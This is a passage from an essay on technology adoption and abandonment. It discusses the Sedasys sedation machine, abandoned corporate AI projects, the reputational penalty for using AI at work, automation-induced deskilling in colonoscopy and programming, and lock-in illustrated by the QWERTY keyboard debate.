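| Sedasys | none | $150 to $200 | $150 to $200 |

Replacing the anaesthetist with the machine would therefore save at least $400 per patient overall, but the clinic would lose at least $150 per patient and have to pay as much as $200,000 for the machine. Payment rules thus discouraged clinics from adopting a machine that could have saved money, just as they had encouraged American clinics to adopt mammography software that didn't help.

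Anaesthetists also opposed Sedasys. The American Society of Anesthesiologists told regulators that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. Its members had an interest in the outcome, since the press was predicting that Sedasys would replace them, but that doesn't make their objections wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) turned the machine down in 2010 over safety concerns, although its advisers had recommended approval.

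The FDA approved the sedation machine Sedasys in May 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults in two kinds of examination, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013). An anaesthesia provider also had to be on call. These limits shrank the market, and the machine was less useful within that market because it could reduce the dose by itself but needed a clinician to increase it. NCSES's *Case study*, a US government summary of the failure, gives the root cause as "no market demand" and says that only a handful of hospitals bought the machine.

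Sedasys is therefore a poor example of a good machine driven off the market by its rivals. It compared well with older sedatives, but an anaesthetist can sedate a patient more deeply and treat sicker patients, so a clinic that already had an anaesthetist might have been worse off with the machine even if it had been free. The hospital at Loma Linda University first used it for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then only for those who were hard to sedate by other means, because each case cost more and took longer to set up. We would expect this from a hospital that follows performance closely. But selective use by a few hospitals was not enough to keep the product on the market, so even the patients it suited could no longer have it.

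Safety concerns might have contributed to the withdrawal of SEDASYS. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in a medical device database, shows that a recall in the FDA's most serious class began ten months earlier. Ethicon denied that safety had influenced its decision, and a restructuring of Johnson & Johnson's device business may have mattered more.

### Abandoned AI projects in companies

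Company surveys that give the impression that most corporate AI fails don't necessarily measure how often companies abandon it. IBM's Institute for Business Value found that only 25% of chief executives reported a return on their investment in AI, and another report found that 16% of AI initiatives had spread across the whole company, according to Chappidi and Singh. Neither figure measures abandonment. An initiative outside the 16% might be a failure, a new pilot, or a program that one department uses every day and no other department needs. A lesser problem is that IBM sells AI and advice on using it, so it can profit from persuading executives that they need help.

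Even a correct abandonment rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a firm tries ten AI systems at £20,000 each, drops nine, and keeps one that saves £400,000. It has abandoned 90% of its projects but is still £200,000 better off. A firm that never drops a system may have chosen unusually well, or it may have stopped checking whether its systems work.

Chappidi and Singh asked practitioners about systems that would never reach an incident database. Their 28 respondents described 12 abandoned AI projects. They cited difficulties in development for 11 of them, such as missing data or a model that wasn't good enough. Eight also involved problems within the organisation, such as changing priorities, and six involved a lack of money, expertise or computing power. Ethical concerns contributed to three. These reasons are very different from those in the public cases, probably because the news doesn't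 cover projects abandoned for lack of data.

Only one of the 12 had been deployed, so the other 11 were never adopted. Some of these decisions also led to more use of AI, or at least of AI built by others. One organisation gave up building its own language model, partly because buying one was cheaper and easier.

The respondents also described five projects that they thought their organisations should have dropped but hadn't. In one, a practitioner had warned that the model might make things up, but the client wanted a solution with AI in it. Lists of abandoned systems leave out such projects, and there were too few volunteers to estimate how common they are.

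Companies that pull back from AI already in use may do so only partly. Chappidi and Singh mention Klarna, a Swedish payments company that backtracked on its "AI-first" policy, as an example of shifting priorities. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the head of a recruitment company who banned AI-written messages between colleagues after receiving too many of them. The employees who sent them had little reason to stop on their own, because the messages saved them time while taking up their readers' time.

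Official statistics would be better evidence than executives' impressions, but the usual figures don't show how many firms stop using AI. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% to 20% in a year. That could mean that 6.5% of firms started and none stopped, or that 10.5% started and 4% stopped, in which case nearly a third of the previous year's users had left. Turnover this high is possible even when the total is steady, as it was among Kenyan farmers who kept switching into and out of hybrid maize. To measure abandonment, statisticians would have to survey the same firms in successive years and ask those that had stopped what they were using instead.

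### Workers with something to lose

Workers can have good reasons to resist a machine that works. The leather cutters in Sialkot told their employers that a better die was no good, because using it would have cut their pay. Chappidi and Singh note that actors' and writers' unions have fought for protection against AI that might replace their members. Workers may also object to AI that monitors them. Johnson and colleagues describe Amazon drivers who put stickers over the AI cameras in their vans, and these drivers would probably have objected to a more accurate camera too.

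Workers who fear for their jobs don't always use AI less, though. Dunham (2026), in *AI is fueling job fears. Strong managers can ease them*, reports that frequent users of AI worry more about losing their jobs than other workers do, and that support from managers can substantially reduce the worry. Frequent use may show people how much of their work AI can do, or people in threatened jobs may use it more to keep up. People who gave up AI out of fear would no longer count as frequent users, so this comparison can't show how many of them there are.

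Workers may also stop using their employer's AI because they prefer a system the employer hasn't approved. Suppose 60 people in an office use the official chatbot, and a year later only 30 do. If 25 of the 30 who stopped now use a better chatbot on their own phones, recorded use has fallen by half, but only five people have given up AI. The common view predicts that people will move to a better tool. A company that looks only at its own software will mistake this move for a rejection of AI, and may not know that client data is now on an outside system.

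### The trust penalty for using AI

Workers may also avoid a useful tool to protect their reputation. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker ran six studies, published in The Leadership Quarterly in 2026, to test whether managers trust employees less for using AI.

Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, describes the first. Pilot participants wrote a social media post promoting a research platform and reported how many minutes they had spent on it. The researchers then recruited 392 full-time managers, who had supervised people for an average of 10.5 years. Each manager learned only whether detection software had classified a post as the worker's own, as AI-generated or as plagiarised. They never saw the post. They then had to choose whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to verify it:

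- A manager who relied on an honest report earned $1.50.
- A manager who relied on an exaggerated report earned nothing.
- A manager who verified the report earned $1.00.

| How the software classified the post | Chance that a manager relied on the report |
|---|---|
| The worker's own | 68% |
| AI-generated | 24% |
| Plagiarised | 11% |

The managers couldn't see the posts, so the fall from 68% to 24% can't reflect the quality of the AI's work. The fall also persisted when the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was.

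The fall probably exaggerates how much the managers' opinions changed. Relying on a report pays better on average only if

*chance that the report is honest × $1.50 > $1.00,*

which means that the manager must think it at least two-thirds likely to be honest. Suppose managers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An average estimate of 71% would lead 68% of them to rely on the report, and an average of 60% would lead 24% to do so. A difference of about 11 points in opinion could therefore produce a difference of 44 points in behaviour, much as a small change in trust can make a plant operator switch to manual control.

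Some suspicion may also have been reasonable, because someone who generates a post in one minute has more room to exaggerate the time it took than someone who spends 20 minutes writing it. The game shows that managers doubt AI users' reports of their own effort, not necessarily their work in general. But the managers also rated AI users lower on ordinary trust questionnaires.

The penalty remained when managers used AI themselves and when the task was unimportant. Permission to use AI didn't remove it either, according to Blizovsky (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan. Only a policy that explicitly encouraged AI reduced the penalty to a level that was not statistically significant, though some penalty may have remained. The sixth study replaced the game with academics' judgements of real work by their graduate students.

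Other researchers have found similar penalties. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, four experiments with 4,439 people showed that workers who use AI expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way. Jessica Reif, who worked on the study, told PsyPost in *People who use AI may pay a social price* that she became interested in the question after meeting employees who hesitated to use AI. They had no complaint about its output but worried about how colleagues would react.

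Managers can also seem less sincere when they rely on AI. Carrier Management reports a study in which 83% of employees considered a supervisor sincere when AI had helped only a little with a message, compared with 40% to 52% when it had helped a lot. The messages included congratulations to a team, which people value partly because someone took the trouble to write them. They may therefore value an AI-written note less even if it is better written. *Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) connects leaders' willingness to hand such communication to AI with what people expect of a leader, particularly care and control.

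None of these experiments followed workers to see whether the penalty made them stop using AI, and workers can avoid it more easily by hiding their use. Suppose a tool saves a worker effort that she values at £1,000 a year, but her chance of a £6,000 raise falls from 50% to 30% if her manager finds out. Being found out would cost her £1,200 on average, more than the saved effort is worth to her, so using the tool is worthwhile only if she can keep the chance of discovery below about 83%.

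People who disclose their use of AI lose trust, according to thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants described in Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Ynetnews' *Half of employees hide their use of AI from managers* reports that in a survey of over 17,000 employees by Slack, which sells workplace software, 48% preferred to hide their use of AI from their managers. Some feared looking lazy or less competent, and preferred to hide it even if that meant giving up tools that would have made them more efficient. Others expected that a manager who learned how much time they were saving would give them more work.

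## Why people keep using a machine once stopping has become costly

A worker who gives up AI to protect her reputation can go back to doing the job by hand, but after years with a machine this may no longer be a good option. She loses skills she no longer practises. She may also have bought equipment and learned routines that depend on the machine, and she may work with people who depend on it too.

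Suppose a translator gets 90% of sentences right and a program gets 85% right, but she uses the program to save time. Three years later she is out of practice and gets only 80% right on her own. The program is now more accurate than she is, although it hasn't improved. If her choice depends on trust minus self-confidence, as it did for the plant operators, she will prefer the program more strongly as her self-confidence falls, even if her trust in it stays the same.

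### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how operators of automated plants lose the skills they need in an emergency. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but operators who only watch get no practice at taking over.

When a machine runs the plant, the operator's physical skills fade first, for lack of practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of only watching, even an operator who was once skilled may handle the plant like a beginner. She will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from her own clumsy correction.

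An operator's knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. She may also not know what the plant has been doing in the last half hour. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

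The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her time were "riding on" the skills of those first operators. If so, the same machine could become more dangerous as they retire.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because the better a system works, the less often operators step in and the faster they lose their skills. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practice on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. At one plant she knew of, operators stayed in practice because they switched it to manual at night whenever managers weren't there to stop them.

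Bainbridge based this argument on how skills work and did not measure how much skill operators had lost. The evidence about pilots is better. In a 2016 study, Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. But the study compared different pilots rather than following the same ones through years of automation. Long-haul pilots also make fewer landings of any kind, so the autopilot is only part of the reason they lack practice.

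### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The most discussed recent evidence comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

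The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues compared about three months before the AI arrived with about three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system.

| | Patients | Share in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
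| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result is that the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The last row matters just as much here. Doctors did no better with AI than they had before it arrived, but a hospital that compared only its AI days with its other days would conclude that AI helped, because the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with it. If AI caused the decline, the hospital now needs AI to offset part of it.

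Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could also distort randomised trials of AI. If doctors in a trial use AI with some patients and not others, their results without it may be worse than normal, which would make AI look better than it is.

But the study can't establish that AI caused the decline. Nobody assigned the before and after periods at random, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) objects that the comparison doesn't separate AI from other changes over time. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, which would also explain why the rate with AI was below the old rate without it, but there are no data on how long they spent looking.

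Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand saw the largest drops, so part of the fall may reflect earlier rates that were high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

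Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons, but the doctors' experience also makes it doubtful that they forgot how to spot an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for the machine's marks. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a job less and pay more attention to others. They don't think it is harmful as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still work without AI, for example by scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

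*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, describes a reassuring result for this kind of AI. Budzyń and colleagues now call their own work hypothesis-generating and want proper trials. That seems right, because a six-point fall would matter a great deal if AI caused it, but one before-and-after study during an unusual winter is not enough to tell whether it did.

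### Programmers who never learn the skill

Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence on beginners, who can fail to learn a skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used it scored 17% lower (*d* = 0.74). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

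Results varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| What people asked the AI to do | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
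| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the machine only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it all the work, and they learned far more. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), 55 students wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, and the web search group scored 69%. Two days later, the ChatGPT group correctly answered 39% of questions about the work, and the web search group correctly answered 52%.

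People may notice that using a machine weakens their understanding of their work and accept this loss. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent did better on the game but understood their own code much less well (*d* above 0.8). They reported this weaker understanding themselves but still preferred agents for their speed and ease of use.

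Over a whole course, the damage is harder to find. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 results from ten studies of programming students. Those who had learned with AI did much better than other students in exams that allowed it (*g* = 0.76), but about the same in exams that banned it (*g* = −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). On average, they had learned roughly as much as other students, though judging only by the exams that allowed AI would make it seem they had learned much more.

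How people practise probably matters more than whether they use AI. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) linked 10,419 users of a programming practice site to the entry lists of two contests that ban AI. The patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to add to their practice and screening out those who use it to replace practice.

Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Few people regret being slow at long division, because a calculator is always available and almost never wrong. The loss matters when the machine can fail, when someone has to check its work, or when a better alternative would require the old skill.

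### Lock-in

People can also find it hard to stop using a machine even if they still have the skills to work without it. Economists call this lock-in. An accounting firm might have trained its staff on one program, bought other software that works only with it, and exchanged files with clients who use it too. Another program would have to be better by enough to make up for losing these advantages.

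*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives a condition for switching much like the one for adopting a machine. The present value of the gain must exceed the cost of switching.

If a better program would save a firm £20,000 a year for five years, those savings are worth about £87,000 today at an interest rate of 5%. The firm should keep its old program if switching costs £100,000, but a new firm with no staff to retrain should buy the better one.

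People may also keep using a machine because others use it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of work he published in 1989, modelled competition between such technologies. In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses the technology that is best for them at that moment.

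In a simple example, half of the buyers prefer system A and half prefer system B. Each existing user of a system makes it worth £1 more to the next buyer.

| | Value of A with no other users | Value of B with no other users |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who prefer A | £10 | £8 |
| Buyers who prefer B | £7 | £11 |
| Average | £8.50 | £9.50 |

At first, everyone buys their favourite. But once B is three users ahead, every later buyer chooses B, even those who prefer A, because the extra users are worth £3 to them and their preference only £2. Once A is five users ahead, every later buyer chooses A.

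Buyers would be better off on average if they all shared B than if they all shared A. Yet A becomes the shared system three times in eight, without anyone making a mistake, just because enough of the buyers who prefer it happen to arrive early. If A has 100 users and B has none, someone who prefers B would give up £100 of value to gain £4 by moving alone.

Sales figures are weak evidence of quality in such a market. Someone who knows only that one system has won should think it 62.5% likely to be the better one, up from 50%. On average, the first 15 buyers determine which system wins. Later sales add no evidence, because those buyers would have bought the leader whether or not it was better.

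### The QWERTY dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. The keyboard's designers arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Once touch typing spread, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew how to use them. Retraining a typist cost more than rearranging the keys, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

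August Dvorak patented a rival keyboard layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it became so much faster that retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Hardly anyone switched, and David concluded that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard.

There is reason to doubt that figure. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, a large employer could have retrained its own typists and profited without waiting for anyone else to switch. Either thousands of firms overlooked this or the gain was not real.

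Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the Dvorak keyboard's supposed advantage over QWERTY was not real. They found the Navy's tests of the keyboard poorly controlled and thought that August Dvorak, who stood to profit from his patent, had probably been involved in them. A better-controlled government test in 1956 had found no case for retraining typists. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) describes how Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the wider theory of lock-in in a series of later publications.

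Their reply badly weakens QWERTY as an example of a market stuck with a worse product, though it doesn't prove that QWERTY is the best possible layout. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that in 1873 the layout was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem. QWERTY could therefore have outlasted the problem it was adopted to solve without being much worse than its rivals.

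Other clear examples are also scarce. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 paper by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no lasting lock-in to an inferior product in their experiments. They concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists". But people in a laboratory don't have to retrain staff or replace equipment, so the experiments are weak evidence about markets where buyers do. Arthur's model shows that a worse technology can win and stay, but not that this happens often.

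### Fair tests of a machine people can't easily leave

Loss of skill and lock-in both weaken the claim that wide use is evidence of quality, but in different ways. If people have lost skills, their continued use of a machine shows at most that it does the work better than they now can. It may still do the work worse than they once did, or could again with some practice. The developers who refuse to work without AI may have lost skills, or AI may have become very good.

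With lock-in, a product's wide use can be a good reason to choose it but poor evidence that it is well designed. A new typist should learn QWERTY because almost every keyboard she uses will have it, even if Dvorak's layout is faster.

An outage takes the machine away from everyone, whatever they think of it, but it can exaggerate how much the machine helps, because people may be out of practice at working without it. Imagine a team that completed 70 cases a day before it got a machine, completes 75 with it, and manages only 60 when the machine breaks down. Judging by the outage, the machine adds 15 cases a day, but the team has gained only five. Using a machine can also improve people's skills. In the customer-support study, agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions were still faster during outages than they had been before they got the AI.

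We learn more from taking a machine away if we can compare the people who lost it with people who never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These people got 71% of the last three problems right, compared with 77% for people who never had the assistant. Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who said they mainly asked for answers scored 65%, and those who said they asked for hints scored 76%.

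People who said they had not used the AI scored 89%, well above the group that never had it. People can't learn more just by having an assistant they ignore, so these groups must have differed in other ways. The overall six-point gap is more reliable, but it comes from a session of about 15 minutes in which correct answers earned no extra money. Some people may just have resented losing the AI's help.

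A fair test of whether people have lost skill would measure how well they do with the machine, just after losing it, and after they have had time to practise without it. The last measurement is the right comparison for an employer thinking of dropping the machine for good, while the second matters to a hospital that has to keep working through a power cut.

Testing for lock-in requires removing whatever makes it hard to leave. Researchers could randomly assign people who can't type yet to learn one of two keyboard layouts, then compare their speed after equal practice. For a product that depends on other users, an employer could move a whole department to the rival system, pay for the retraining, and wait until people are used to it. If they then kept the rival system when they could easily go back, that would be much better evidence of its quality than years of renewals by customers who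 couldn't easily leave.
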